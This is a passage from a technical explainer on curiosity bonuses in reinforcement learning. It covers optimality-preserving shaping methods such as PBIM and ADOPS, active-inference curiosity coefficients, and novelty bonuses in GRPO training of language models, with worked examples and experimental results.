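| Repayment after 10 steps | 37.4 (1.01) | 37.6 (1.17) | 37.6 (1.18) |

In the two harder settings, the agent couldn't solve the task without a bonus. With the ordinary bonus, it solved the task but took about 60 steps per episode. Normalized PBIM cut this to about 51 and converged sooner. The first column shows that an agent can finish in about 36 steps, and the shortest route doesn't depend on γ. So after 10 million steps of training, the PBIM agent still took about 15 more steps per episode than it needed to, even though the best policy under its reward takes the shortest route.

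The same guarantee applies to the bonuses in the last three rows. One of these agents came close to the best policy in every setting, one fell well short of it in two settings, and one almost never reached the goal in those two. Designers can't use the theorem to tell these bonuses apart in advance. Taking the bonus back after a single step, which amounts to rewarding the change in novelty, was also unreliable. Without normalization, the agent trained this way never converged at α = 0.02, but at α = 0.025 it found the shortest routes of any method, averaging 35.7 steps.

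### Distraction beside a cliff

In Cliff Walking, the agent crosses a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the squares between them are a cliff. Falling gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode, reaching the goal gives 100, and every other step gives −1. The best route runs along the cliff's edge, takes 13 steps and has a total reward of 88. Ordinary Q-learning finds this route without a bonus, so adding one can only interfere. To keep the bonus from fading, Forbes and colleagues slowed the training of random network distillation's predictor and multiplied the bonus by 1,000.

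In the first experiment, neither agents with the ordinary bonus nor agents with unnormalized PBIM learned to reach the goal in 4,000 episodes. Agents with normalized PBIM earned as much as agents with no bonus and followed the same route along the cliff.

Forbes and colleagues found less damage in their follow-up. They trained the agents for 5,000 episodes and reduced their random moves much faster. Agents without a bonus found the best route in about 500 episodes, and agents with the ordinary bonus earned similar rewards by about episode 4,000, so much of the harm in that experiment was slower learning. When the trained agents ran without random moves, only three kinds took the 13-step route in all ten runs: those with no bonus and the two kinds whose bonuses were taken back after one step. Agents with PBIM did not take it in every run, although their most common choices across the runs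 trace the best route.

### When the repayment becomes too large

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried these conversions on *Montezuma's Revenge* with random network distillation. Agents with PBIM almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored a point.

This happened because the repayment for a bonus grows with each step of delay. Episodes could last 4,500 steps and the discount factor for the bonus was 0.99, so a bonus of 1 could grow into a repayment on the order of 10¹⁹. In DoorKey, where episodes lasted at most 640 steps, the repayment was at most about 620 times the bonus. Discounting cancels this growth in theory, but the learner still has to train on the enormous number it receives at the end. Repaying the bonus after one step avoided such large numbers, but those agents still scored significantly lower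 than agents with the ordinary bonus.

Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), a method by Behboudian and colleagues, preserves the optimal policies by reducing the curiosity weight to zero during training. In this test the weight reached zero halfway through. The agents did well early on, but their scores dropped rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered, even though the task reward was then the only reward left.

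The 2025 method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only where it would alter the agent's preferences. The learner keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. For each action, the method compares the expected task reward with what the current policy would earn:

- If the action is worse for the task but the bonus would make it look at least as good overall, the method lowers the bonus until the action falls just short.
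- If the action is at least as good for the task but would look worse overall, the method raises the bonus until it no longer does.
- Otherwise the bonus stays as it is.

If the robot at the front door has a policy of delivering at once, entering the room first lowers its task reward by 1, so ADOPS reduces a weighted bonus of 3 to slightly less than 1. A weighted bonus of 0.2 is too small to change the robot's choice, so ADOPS leaves it unchanged.

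Potential-based methods require the expected total of future bonuses to be the same whichever action the agent takes next. ADOPS lets the totals differ as long as the best action for the task remains the best overall. Forbes and colleagues prove that ADOPS therefore allows bonuses that potential-based methods cannot produce. Their example is a bonus equal to the task reward, which doubles every return without changing the ranking of policies. ADOPS also works in tasks that never end and with bonuses that depend on later actions.

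The proof assumes that the learning algorithm settles only on *stable* policies. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives a policy that the agent would prefer under any mixture of the two. Any competent algorithm should meet this condition by the time it converges. The proof also requires estimates of future task reward and future bonus that are accurate or at least have bounded errors, which is harder to satisfy. As with EIPO and Agent57, the method has little information to use until the agent finds a reward.

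Because the estimates improve with training, one variant introduces the correction gradually. It scored highest in *Montezuma's Revenge* and is the only variant reported to beat the ordinary bonus by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). All three variants clearly outperformed PIES and the repayment methods. These results come from one game, and a higher score doesn't confirm that the best policy is unchanged. Confirming that would require knowing the best policy.

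The experiment also showed that limiting the size of each task reward can change the best policy. Under the limit that Burda and colleagues used, a prize of 1,000 points gives the agent the same reward as one of 2,000, so the agent has no reason to collect the larger one first. Forbes and colleagues therefore trained on the real points, divided by 1,000.

### A bonus that fades as the agent learns

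A bonus can also lose its influence because the agent has nothing left to learn. Caron and colleagues prove that under a bonus for information gain, the expected return of each policy converges to its return from the task reward alone. If the bonus has changed the optimum, the change is temporary. The proof has four main conditions:

- The agent's initial beliefs give some probability to models arbitrarily close to the truth.
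- The data can distinguish the true model from the alternatives.
- Each outcome is a predictable value plus random noise with a bell-curve distribution of constant width.
- The amount of data grows without limit.

With further assumptions about how smoothly outcomes vary, the bonus shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d/α)). Here n is the number of observations, d is the number of quantities that describe a state and action, and α now measures smoothness. For d = 2 and α = 2, the bonus falls as n^(−1/3). The robot with a curiosity weight of 3 stops preferring the unseen room once the unweighted bonus drops from 1 to below 1/3, which at this rate takes 27 times as much data. With d = 10 it would take about 2,200 times as much. (An agent that chooses its observations well may do better, since the rate assumes data collected without a strategy.)

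Exact information gain takes a lot of computation, so Caron and colleagues approximate it by the disagreement among several neural networks trained to predict the environment. They tested this on Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They added random noise, which in one version grew stronger at high speeds and near the valley floor. The approximate information gain fell towards zero in both versions, even though the varying noise breaks the third condition. Prediction error levelled off at a higher value.

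With this bonus, an agent that used the learned model to plan ahead reached the top within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs with varying noise and 17 of 20 with constant noise. When the bonus was based on total uncertainty, including noise, instead of information gain, the agent succeeded in only 8 and 10 runs, respectively. With constant noise, a standard PPO agent that received the information-gain bonus but did not plan never reached the top within 1,000 steps. Its bonus would have faded eventually, but the agent needed far more experience than it had.

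A fading bonus can still change which policy is best while it lasts, which a potential-based bonus never does. The fading bonus also rewards information that the task doesn't need, as other curiosity bonuses do.

### Harm during training

All of these proofs compare policies by their expected reward. None limits what an agent does while it is still learning, so the guarantee holds no matter how many times the agent falls off the cliff. Forbes and colleagues also tried a cliff 50 squares long. In their first experiment, average returns were still below −100 after 10,000 episodes, so the agents typically explored for a while and then fell. Agents with normalized PBIM did significantly better than agents with no bonus, and began to escape this pattern near the end.

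PBIM subtracts a robot's curiosity bonus at the end of the episode, but anything a real robot broke while exploring stays broken. If the task reward doesn't account for breakage, even the best policy may break things, and a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged won't correct that.

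## Active inference: setting the weight by what is still unknown

*Active inference*, a theory of behavior from computational neuroscience, makes information part of the agent's score, whereas the methods described so far add a curiosity bonus to a task reward. The agent keeps explicit probabilistic beliefs about what it doesn't know. It scores each action by how much information it expects to gain (the *epistemic value*) and how well it expects the action to serve its goal (the *pragmatic value*). It then chooses the action with the lowest *expected free energy*, which combines the two values.

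*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a gambling game. One of two arms pays and the other loses money, and the player can't switch after choosing one. A third arm pays nothing but reveals which of the others pays. An active inference agent pulls the third arm first because of its epistemic value, which disappears once the agent knows which arm pays.

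According to Friston and colleagues, the game confounds agents that only maximize expected payoff, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. The payoffs are equal if the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance. If it can wait for the answer before choosing, looking first guarantees a win, and the value of information alone is reason enough to look. The "sophisticated" agent in the paper plans this way, by considering what it will believe after each possible observation. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that expected free energy also makes an agent seek information its task doesn't require. The agent can therefore still explore too much, and the weight on information still matters.

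### Scoring an action

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, turn the theory into a rule for choosing the next experiment or measurement. The agent picks the action with the highest

score = β × expected information gain − expected penalty.

The penalty measures how far an outcome falls short of the goal. The *curiosity coefficient* β plays the role of the curiosity weight λ. Designers also choose which unknown the information gain refers to. For the robot, it could be the location of the toolbox rather than the layout of the whole building, so mapping an attic would earn nothing unless it helped locate the toolbox.

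Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the toolbox being in the east wing and the west wing. It can look through a dirty window, an observation that is right 80 per cent of the time, or walk to an office and read an inventory that shows the location with certainty. Looking through the window provides 0.278 bits of information and has an expected delay penalty of 0.2. Reading the inventory provides 1 bit and has an expected delay penalty of 0.6.

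| β | Score of the window | Score of the inventory | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | Window |
| 0.5 | −0.061 | −0.1 | Window |
| 0.6 | −0.033 | 0 | Inventory |
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.4 | Inventory |

The robot's choice changes at β ≈ 0.55. Once it has read the inventory, it can learn nothing more about the toolbox from either action, so the size of β no longer affects its choices.

In the derivation, β measures how weakly the agent prefers good outcomes to bad ones. The agent's preference for an outcome with penalty h is proportional to e^(−h/β). An outcome with a penalty of 1 gets 37 per cent of the preference given to an outcome with no penalty when β = 1, and less than 1 per cent when β = 0.2. Raising the agent's curiosity is therefore the same as weakening its preference for good outcomes.

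### How much curiosity is enough

In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, the same group (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) proves that this rule leads an agent both to the truth and to good decisions if the agent has what they call *sufficient curiosity* and some assumptions about the problem hold. Sufficient curiosity means that, at every step, β is at least the smallest ratio of expected penalty to expected information gain among the available actions. In the robot's case the ratios are 0.6 for the inventory and 0.72 for the window, so β must be at least 0.6, which gives at least one action a score of zero or more.

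The agent always takes the action with the highest score, so the expected penalty of its choice is never more than β times the information it expects to gain. It can't gain more information about a fixed question than the uncertainty it started with. An agent that begins with 2 bits of uncertainty and keeps β at 2 can therefore expect a total penalty of at most 4, provided the condition always holds.

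The first theorem concerns the agent's beliefs. Let H₀ be the initial uncertainty and let A measure how much worse the wrong hypotheses expect the outcome to be than the true one does. To reduce the expected probability on wrong hypotheses to ε, the agent needs at most

β × H₀ / (A × ε)

steps, using the largest β and the smallest A along the way. With H₀ = 2 bits, β = 2, A = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that is 80 steps. Doubling β doubles it to 160, so the best guarantee comes from the smallest coefficient that satisfies the condition.

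The proof is slightly weaker than the theorem. It bounds the average probability that the agent assigns to wrong hypotheses over the whole period, so this probability is low enough at some step, but not necessarily the last. If β stays below a fixed limit and A stays above a fixed positive number forever, the agent's beliefs converge on the truth.

The second theorem is about *cumulative regret*, the total shortfall from the best possible outcomes over T steps. It covers agents that model an unknown function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of uncertainty at every point. With high probability, the regret is at most

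βρ + Lc√(Tρ) + (B₁ + … + B_T).

Here ρ is the most information that T observations could provide, L limits how sharply regret changes with the outcome, and c depends on the noise and the required confidence. Each B is the largest error in the agent's estimate of regret at that step. The first term again grows in proportion to β. The last term adds up the errors from every step, so a slightly wrong goal keeps raising the bound. An error of 0.1 at every step adds 100 to the bound after 1,000 steps, and more curiosity about the function does not remove it.

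Li and colleagues tested the first theorem in a simulation with six possible hidden states and four actions, only one of which clearly distinguished the states. They ran it five times each with β at 0.05, 0.8 and 2, and report that the agent learned the true state reliably only when its curiosity was high enough. Learning stalled when A was negative.

For the second theorem, the agent searched for the highest of 200 points on a curve, with β at 0.3, 1, 3 or 6. As long as curiosity was sufficient, smaller values of β gave less regret. Li and colleagues also added an error to the agent's estimate of regret. At full strength, this error reversed the goal, making outcomes further below the best look better. The goal stayed reversed for about 35 steps when the error faded slowly and about three when it faded quickly. Regret was higher when the error lasted longer.

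They then simulated practical problems. An agent identifying features of a chemical plume needed a larger β when its sensor readings were only weakly related to those features, but too large a β made its estimates worse. In a small power network, they compared β at 0.1, 1 and 10. Regret levelled off only when β was large enough, and raising β further added regret before it levelled off. An agent that weighted service to priority areas at five times the proper value accumulated regret at a roughly constant rate.

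### When the guarantees don't apply

The main objection to these guarantees is that they assume away much of what makes exploration difficult. They require one of the agent's hypotheses to be true. If the toolbox is in the basement, a robot that considers only the east and west wings may become confident in one of them, and more curiosity about which wing won't help. Li and colleagues acknowledge that performance can suffer when the model is wrong, when the environment changes, or when the agent can't observe everything relevant.

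The theorem also requires the wrong hypotheses to predict, on average, a higher penalty than the true one does. Li and colleagues describe this condition as being able to tell the hypotheses apart, but the formula for A requires more than that. The condition can fail when a robot wrongly believes the toolbox is nearby, because that belief predicts a lower penalty than the truth does. The robot might still discover its mistake by going to look, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. If every outcome is equally acceptable, as in a purely scientific experiment, A is zero and the bound is infinite, even though the agent may still learn well.

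Sufficient curiosity can also be impossible to maintain with a fixed β, because the information runs out while some of the penalty remains. On the curve with 200 points, noise leaves an average penalty of about 0.04 even at the best point. The hundredth reading at that point provides only about 0.007 bits, or 0.005 in the formula's natural units, so β would have to be about 8 to justify it. Other points may at first offer more information relative to their penalty, but eventually there is little left to learn anywhere on a smooth curve. Raising β to compensate weakens both guarantees.

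Their practical advice reflects this problem. After the first theorem, they suggest raising β when the expected information gain is small. After the second, they suggest lowering it as the agent becomes more confident. These suggestions conflict late in learning, when the agent is confident and expects to gain little information.

### A coefficient that changes over time

In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, Li and colleagues combine both suggestions in a schedule that recalculates β before each choice:

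1. The *feedforward* part estimates how large β must be for information to compete with the goal. For each informative action, the schedule divides the expected penalty by the expected information gain, and then picks a value from high in the resulting list, by default the 75th percentile. This part rises when information is scarce.
2. The *feedback* part measures how much of the initial uncertainty remains. It starts at a chosen gain k and falls to zero as the agent reaches the knowledge it was after.
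3. The schedule multiplies the two parts and keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum.

Suppose the feedforward part is 3, k is 1, and the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. The coefficient β is initially 3. When 0.5 bits remain, the feedback part is 0.25 and β drops to 0.75. When no uncertainty remains, β is at its minimum, 0.001 in the experiments, and the agent pursues only its goal. As uncertainty shrinks, β can fall below the level the theorems require, so they don't automatically cover an agent with this schedule.

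The schedule also depends on the agent's estimate of its uncertainty. If the robot were confidently wrong about the toolbox, its uncertainty would be low, so the feedback part would reduce its curiosity just when it needed to consider the basement.

Li and colleagues tested the schedule in three simulated monitoring tasks, with eight measurements per run and 20 runs. In the first, the agent had to locate the source of a plume well enough to send a response team, although its initial beliefs favored the wrong area. In the second, mistakes were more costly in some places than in others. In the third, it had to choose two of six suspected leaks to repair. The pragmatic part of the score was the expected improvement in the final decision, which is Howard's value of information. The results below are the expected losses under the agent's beliefs, averaged over the run, and lower is better:

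| Method | Locating a source | Unequal stakes | Choosing repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing coefficient | 0.0072 | 0.0360 | 16.42 |
| Fixed β = 5 | 0.0133 | 0.0432 | 14.85 |
| Value of information only | 0.0118 | 0.0357 | 15.57 |
| Information gain only | 0.0133 | 0.0432 | 24.54 |

The schedule clearly performed best on the first task, where its loss was 39 per cent lower than that of the value of information alone. On the other two tasks, the differences between them could easily be due to chance. A fixed coefficient of 5 gave the same results as information gain alone on the first two tasks, so at that size the goal apparently had no effect on the agent's choices.

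In a separate test of five fixed values, the best for the three tasks were 0.1, 0 and 5. The zero means that in the second task the agent needed no curiosity beyond the value of information. The third task rewarded persistence because the two real leaks were weak and the agent initially thought them unlikely, but missing them would do great harm. The schedule may have reduced curiosity too soon in that task, because its measure of uncertainty counted all six suspected leaks equally, regardless of how much harm each could do.

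The schedule needs less tuning than a fixed coefficient, but it still needs some. Of the 27 schedule settings tested, 12 came within 5 per cent of the best schedule for their task. Only three of the 15 fixed settings came that close to the best fixed value, and those three were the best values themselves. A poor choice of k could still raise the loss in the first task by 68 per cent. The main experiments used k = 4 for choosing repairs and k = 1 for the other tasks.

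Curiosity helped more when the goal was variety. In a search for active drug molecules, an agent could test 50 of 1,040 candidates and started with examples from one chemical family. With the schedule, it found active molecules in an average of 9.75 new families, compared with 2.00 for an agent that maximized only immediate expected coverage. A competing method found more active molecules, but in fewer families.

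The object of an agent's curiosity can matter more than its strength. In another test, with fixed coefficients, an agent had to design an energy system for a user whose preferences it didn't know. It scored −1.953 when it pursued only its current estimate of the goal. Adding curiosity about the user's preferences raised the score to 5.919. Also adding curiosity about how the designs would perform left the score about the same, at 5.859.

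### Switching between curiosity and reward

Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, avoid adding information and reward together. Their agent has one policy for collecting information and another for collecting reward, and lets whichever has the higher value act. In the version they simulated, the agent explores if

last information value − η > last reward.

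The *boredom threshold*, η, stops the agent from pursuing trivial amounts of information. If η is 0.1, the last information value was 0.5 and the last reward was 0.2, the agent explores. When the information value falls to 0.25, it switches to collecting reward.

Peterson and Verstynen define information value by how much an observation changes the agent's memory, even if the change is useless or inaccurate. They assume that repeated observations eventually stop changing the memory much. An agent that kept rewriting its memory in response to a television showing random images would violate this assumption and might never get bored.

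In games with 4 to 121 choices and uncertain payoffs, the switching agent matched or slightly outperformed agents that added a bonus to the reward. In a game where the best choice looked poor for the first 20 turns, it did much better than the other agents, which scored little above chance. Across 1,000 random settings for each agent, the switching agent earned substantially more reward overall, so it depends less on careful tuning.

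The rule still contains a hidden weight of 1, because it compares information directly with reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten would therefore make the agent explore less. Peterson and Verstynen justify the comparison by conjecturing that information and reward are equally important for survival. They also tuned η for each task and say they cannot yet derive the right value from the problem.

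Their proof shows that the rule maximizes a total that counts, at each step, the larger of the information value and the reward. This differs from the usual goal, and an agent can do well on it while earning less task reward than it could. They accept that they have replaced an intractable problem with a related one they can solve, and argue that curiosity is useful enough to justify the change. Their evidence that the rule also works for collecting reward comes from the simulations.

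### Curiosity about one question

Specific curiosity needs no weight to end it, because it ends when the agent finds the answer. Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, built a small agent that works this way. They separate the situation that raises a question from the one that answers it. A novelty bonus encourages the agent to return to the place where it received the bonus, whereas a person curious about the back of a mug turns the mug around.

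The agent moves through an 11-by-11 grid. Whenever it reaches the center, it becomes curious, and the program places the answer in one of nine squares near the top. A temporary set of values then leads the agent straight to that square. When it arrives, the program erases those values and the curiosity ends. A second, permanent set of values records the agent's long-term preferences.

After 5,000 steps, averaged over 30 runs, the squares with answers had gained little permanent value, so the agent had no lasting reason to return to them. The center had gained the most, and the agent took increasingly direct routes to it. Ady and colleagues intended this result and compare it to people picking up puzzles and mystery novels to become curious. But it also means that an agent can develop a lasting preference for finding new questions, even if its curiosity about each one ends.

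The grid contained no task reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether that preference would interfere with a task. The designers also programmed the question and the location of its answer. A working agent would have to notice what it doesn't know, predict where to find the answer and decide whether the answer is worth the delay.

Evidence from people is limited too. In their survey of curiosity research, Ady and colleagues found few experiments that directly tested whether curiosity stops once people have an answer. In one, people who saw a blurred picture and then the clear version reported less curiosity than people who saw only the blurred one. In another, people who were curious about one trivia question were more likely to be curious about the next, whether or not they received the first answer. Ady and colleagues interpret the curiosity about the next question as a new instance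 that began after the first had ended.

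## Curiosity bonuses in training language models to reason

An active inference agent can calculate its remaining uncertainty because its designers gave it a list of hypotheses. A language model working on a mathematics problem has no such list, so researchers who want to reward it for novelty have to decide what counts as novel in its reasoning. Most of them set the curiosity weight by hand. Since 2025 several groups have tried rewarding novelty, and some have tested what happens when the weight is too high, or when the bonus stays on too long or rewards the wrong kind of novelty.

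### How the training narrows a model's answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of training methods, describe the model as the policy, each token as an action and each complete response as an episode. If a problem has a checkable answer, a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works like this:

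1. The model writes several responses to the same problem, for example eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a task reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*.
4. Training makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely, and those of responses with negative advantages less likely.

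If two of the eight responses are right, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right response gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

This procedure can only strengthen methods that the model tries. Suppose it can solve a problem in two ways, using algebra 90 per cent of the time and geometry 10 per cent. In 43 per cent of groups of eight responses, none uses geometry, so only algebra can be rewarded. Algebra then becomes more likely, and geometry appears in even fewer groups. Researchers call the result *entropy collapse*, because the entropy of the model's choices drops sharply and the model keeps producing nearly the same response.

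A model's average accuracy can rise even as the range of problems it can solve shrinks. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) extended GRPO training of a mathematics model from 120 to 260 steps. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose slightly, from 40.5 to 41.0 per cent. But its *pass@k*, the share of problems it answered correctly at least once in many attempts, fell from 65.8 to 61.6 per cent. The longer training had made the model slightly more reliable on problems it could already solve, but left it unable to solve some others.

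This training usually has no penalty for delay. Yang and colleagues note that nearly everyone sets the discount factor γ to 1, so a right answer is worth the same after 3,000 tokens as after 300. In the search for offers, exploring was worthwhile if the weighted bonus per step exceeded (1 − γ)R, which is zero when γ is 1. Any fixed bonus per token would therefore reward the model for writing until it reached the length limit. Most of the bonuses described below avoid this by averaging the bonus over the response or scoring the response as a whole.

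### A bonus for unfamiliar responses

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to count how often the model had produced similar reasoning. They converted each response into a short code and counted the codes, but most responses had the same code or a neighbouring one. They then turned to the model's own probabilities. Their method, curiosity-driven exploration, has two versions, and the simpler one uses the bonus

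B = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T),

where T is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. (B is the logarithm of *perplexity*, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model.) If every token had a probability of 0.9, B is 0.105, and if every token had a probability of 0.5, it is 0.693.

The reward for a response is then

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB).

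Here r is the task reward, ω is the curiosity weight, α scales the bonus and κ limits it. Dai and colleagues used α = 1 and κ = 3, so the bonus before weighting is never more than a third of the size of the task reward. With ω = 1, a right answer receives 1.105 if the response was familiar to the model and 1.333 if it was unfamiliar. A wrong answer receives −0.895 if familiar and −0.667 if unfamiliar. The total reward is therefore highest for unusual solutions that work and lowest for confident mistakes.

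Because of the limit, any right answer earns more than any wrong one, but the bonus can still change which policy earns the most on average. A model that is always right and completely certain of every token earns 1 per response, while a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always collects the largest bonus averages 1.133. However, GRPO compares responses only within a group, and training won't necessarily arrive at the less accurate policy.

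Dai and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 300 steps and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. GRPO alone raised its average accuracy from 9.2 to 48.2 per cent, and adding the bonus raised it to 50.6. On the two hardest sets, from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the bonus added 2.5 points each. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and the model attempted each problem 16 times, so 2.5 points is 12 more correct answers out of 480.

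With the bonus, accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems rose more slowly at first than with GRPO alone, but later overtook it. Under GRPO alone, the model began with more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference disappeared during training. The bonus helped preserve the difference, so the model's confidence remained informative about whether its answers were right.

### Four schedules for the weight

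Dai and colleagues compared four schedules for ω. One kept it constant, two reduced it gradually, either linearly or along a cosine curve, and the "staircase" kept it high early on and then removed it abruptly. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the two AIME sets combined. The last column averages pass@16 over the three sets other than MATH, for which they don't report it.

| Schedule | MATH | AMC23 | AIME | Average of four sets | Pass@16 |
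|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.9 | 48.2 | 57.4 |
| Constant | 85.1 | 64.5 | 21.6 | 48.2 | 53.3 |
| Linear | 85.4 | 66.1 | 21.7 | 48.7 | 57.6 |
| Cosine | 86.7 | 68.1 | 22.0 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| Staircase | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.4 | 50.6 | 59.3 |

With a constant weight, the bonus had no effect on average accuracy. It raised the score slightly on the harder sets and lowered it on MATH, the easiest. It also reduced pass@16 by about four points, even though an exploration bonus is meant to help the model find more ways to a right answer.

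The constant and staircase runs shared the same early training, so the difference between them comes from leaving the bonus on. Unlike a visit-count bonus, this one doesn't fade as the model gains experience. Averaged over the model's own responses, it roughly measures entropy, and a response the model is certain of earns no bonus, however well it works. The constant weight therefore kept pushing the model away from certainty. Entropy kept fluctuating in the constant run, while the staircase run became more stable.

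Dai and colleagues suggest that the gradual schedules did less well because they weakened the bonus too early. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also have contributed, though they didn't test this. If all eight responses are wrong, four with a weighted bonus of 0.1 and four with 0.3, their rewards are −0.9 and −0.7, which GRPO converts to advantages of −1 and 1. Training then pushes the model towards the less familiar wrong responses as strongly as it would towards right ones in a group that was half right and half wrong. Halving ω halves both the differences between rewards and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. In groups like this one, a gradual schedule barely weakens the bonus until ω is almost zero, whereas the staircase removes it completely.

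These results are consistent with the bonus changing the optimal policy only while it is on, but the constant-weight run may instead have needed more than 300 steps. The scores have no margins of error, and the linear schedule's half-point advantage over the constant weight could easily be chance. The staircase schedule worked here, whereas in *Montezuma's Revenge* scores collapsed as PIES reduced the weight to zero. A language model that already answers many problems correctly still has plenty of task reward to learn from once the bonus is gone.

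### Disagreement among value heads

The second version of the bonus works with PPO, which trains a *value network* to predict the reward from a partly written response. Dai and colleagues gave this network several output layers, or *heads*, that each predict the reward. The bonus is the standard deviation of their predictions. If four heads predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the bonus is about 0.22, and if they all predict 0.5, it is zero. The training algorithm multiplies the bonus by 0.5, limits it to a third of the size of the token's advantage, and adds it to that advantage.

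The heads agreed more as training went on, so this bonus shrank without a schedule, and Dai and colleagues kept its weight constant. The heads also disagreed less on training problems than on unfamiliar ones, as expected if their disagreement measures novelty. PPO alone averaged 46.5 per cent. Adding the bonus with two heads raised the average only to 46.6, while four, eight and sixteen heads raised it to 48.5, 48.1 and 48.6. The gains were uneven, and accuracy on MATH fell from 86.6 to 85.1 with eight heads.

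They prove that in a simplified setting the disagreement approximates a count-based bonus. The proof relies on each head learning from a different random part of the data, and the bonus it predicts is zero if every head sees all the data. In the main runs with two and four heads, every head saw all the data. The disagreement in those runs must have come from another source, such as the heads' random starting values, so the proof doesn't explain the gain with four heads.

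### Counting without counting

Zhang and colleagues made counts work by using a *coin flip network*. Each time a situation occurs, the program flips a set of coins, records each as 1 or −1, and trains the network to predict them. The flips are random, so the network's best prediction is the average of all the flips it has seen for that situation. After one visit the average is 1 or −1, and its square is 1. The expected square is 1/4 after four visits and 1/100 after a hundred. Squaring the network's output therefore estimates 1/N, where N is the number of visits. The network is a second copy of the language model with a small added layer that outputs 20 numbers, so it can treat similar passages as repeat visits.

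Their method, MERCI, calculates this estimate for every token and filters the results in three stages:

- It keeps only the tokens with the highest values in each response, the top 30 per cent for mathematics.
- It keeps only runs of neighbouring high-value tokens and drops isolated ones.
- It removes novelty that is irrelevant to the problem, such as rare characters, meaningless repetition and unneeded computer code.

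The model sometimes wrote a Python program in the middle of a mathematics solution, together with the program's supposed output, although it could not run code. This was a problem because the coin flip network gave high values to these passages as well as to new lines of reasoning.

MERCI then averages the remaining values over the length of the response, takes the square root and compares the result with the other responses in the group. Only responses with above-average novelty get a bonus. The bonus's weight rises for ten steps to a maximum of 0.4 with GRPO, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. MERCI also limits the bonus to half the size of the response's original advantage, so a right response with an advantage of 1.2 can rise to 1.8 at most, and a wrong one at −0.8 can rise only to −0.4. When all responses in a group are right or all are wrong, the original advantages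 are zero, so the bonus is zero too. This prevents the issue with uniform groups described above, but it also means the bonus can't help with problems the model never solves.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The results are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Version | Pass@k | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 65.8 | 40.5 |
| Full method | 67.4 | 42.2 |
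| Without the filter for irrelevant novelty | 63.8 | 38.9 |
| Without the other two filters | 65.6 | 41.2 |
| Bonus added to single tokens, not whole responses | 63.2 | 39.3 |

Without the filter for irrelevant novelty, the bonus reduced pass@k by 2.0 points and accuracy by 1.6 compared with no bonus. This is the clearest sign of diversion in these experiments, and it resembles the television problem, except that the model writes the distracting material itself. The cap on the bonus and the falling weight were both still in place, so limiting the size of the bonus did not make up for rewarding irrelevant novelty. The scores don't show how much unneeded code the model wrote, or whether it would have recovered with more training. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version without the cap.

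The filter also depends on designers recognizing irrelevant novelty in advance. Code, for example, can be useless in one task but essential in another. Zhang and colleagues note that the filter is optional and can vary with the task.

The full method also improved a model that writes database queries. On a test set unlike its training data, accuracy was 74.7 per cent with GRPO and 78.0 with MERCI. But before any reinforcement learning, the model produced at least one correct query in 16 attempts for 94.6 per cent of the questions. This fell to 82.9 per cent with GRPO alone and to 85.6 with the bonus.

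### Novelty only for right answers

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, give a novelty bonus only to responses with correct answers. A small separate network converts each response into a list of numbers so that responses can be compared. The bonus is 1 minus the response's similarity to the most similar response in memory, which holds the model's recent correct answers to the same problem and the other responses in the group. They add the bonus after GRPO has calculated the advantages, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't inflate it. If all responses to an easy problem are correct, plain GRPO provides no learning signal, but this bonus still favours the more original solutions.

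When every response is wrong, a second technique has the model continue from the opening of one of its earlier attempts. It selects the opening that the model wrote with the lowest entropy, because such openings were somewhat more likely to lead to a right answer in tests. This is almost the opposite of a curiosity bonus, since it returns the model to where it was most certain.

On six mathematics benchmarks, GRPO brought a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 47.1 per cent accuracy and 66.4 per cent on pass@16. The novelty bonus alone raised these to 51.1 and 70.6, and both techniques together to 52.0 and 73.2. Hu and colleagues then varied the weight of the bonus while keeping the restarts:

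| Novelty weight | Accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| 0.5 | 48.2 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 60.9 |

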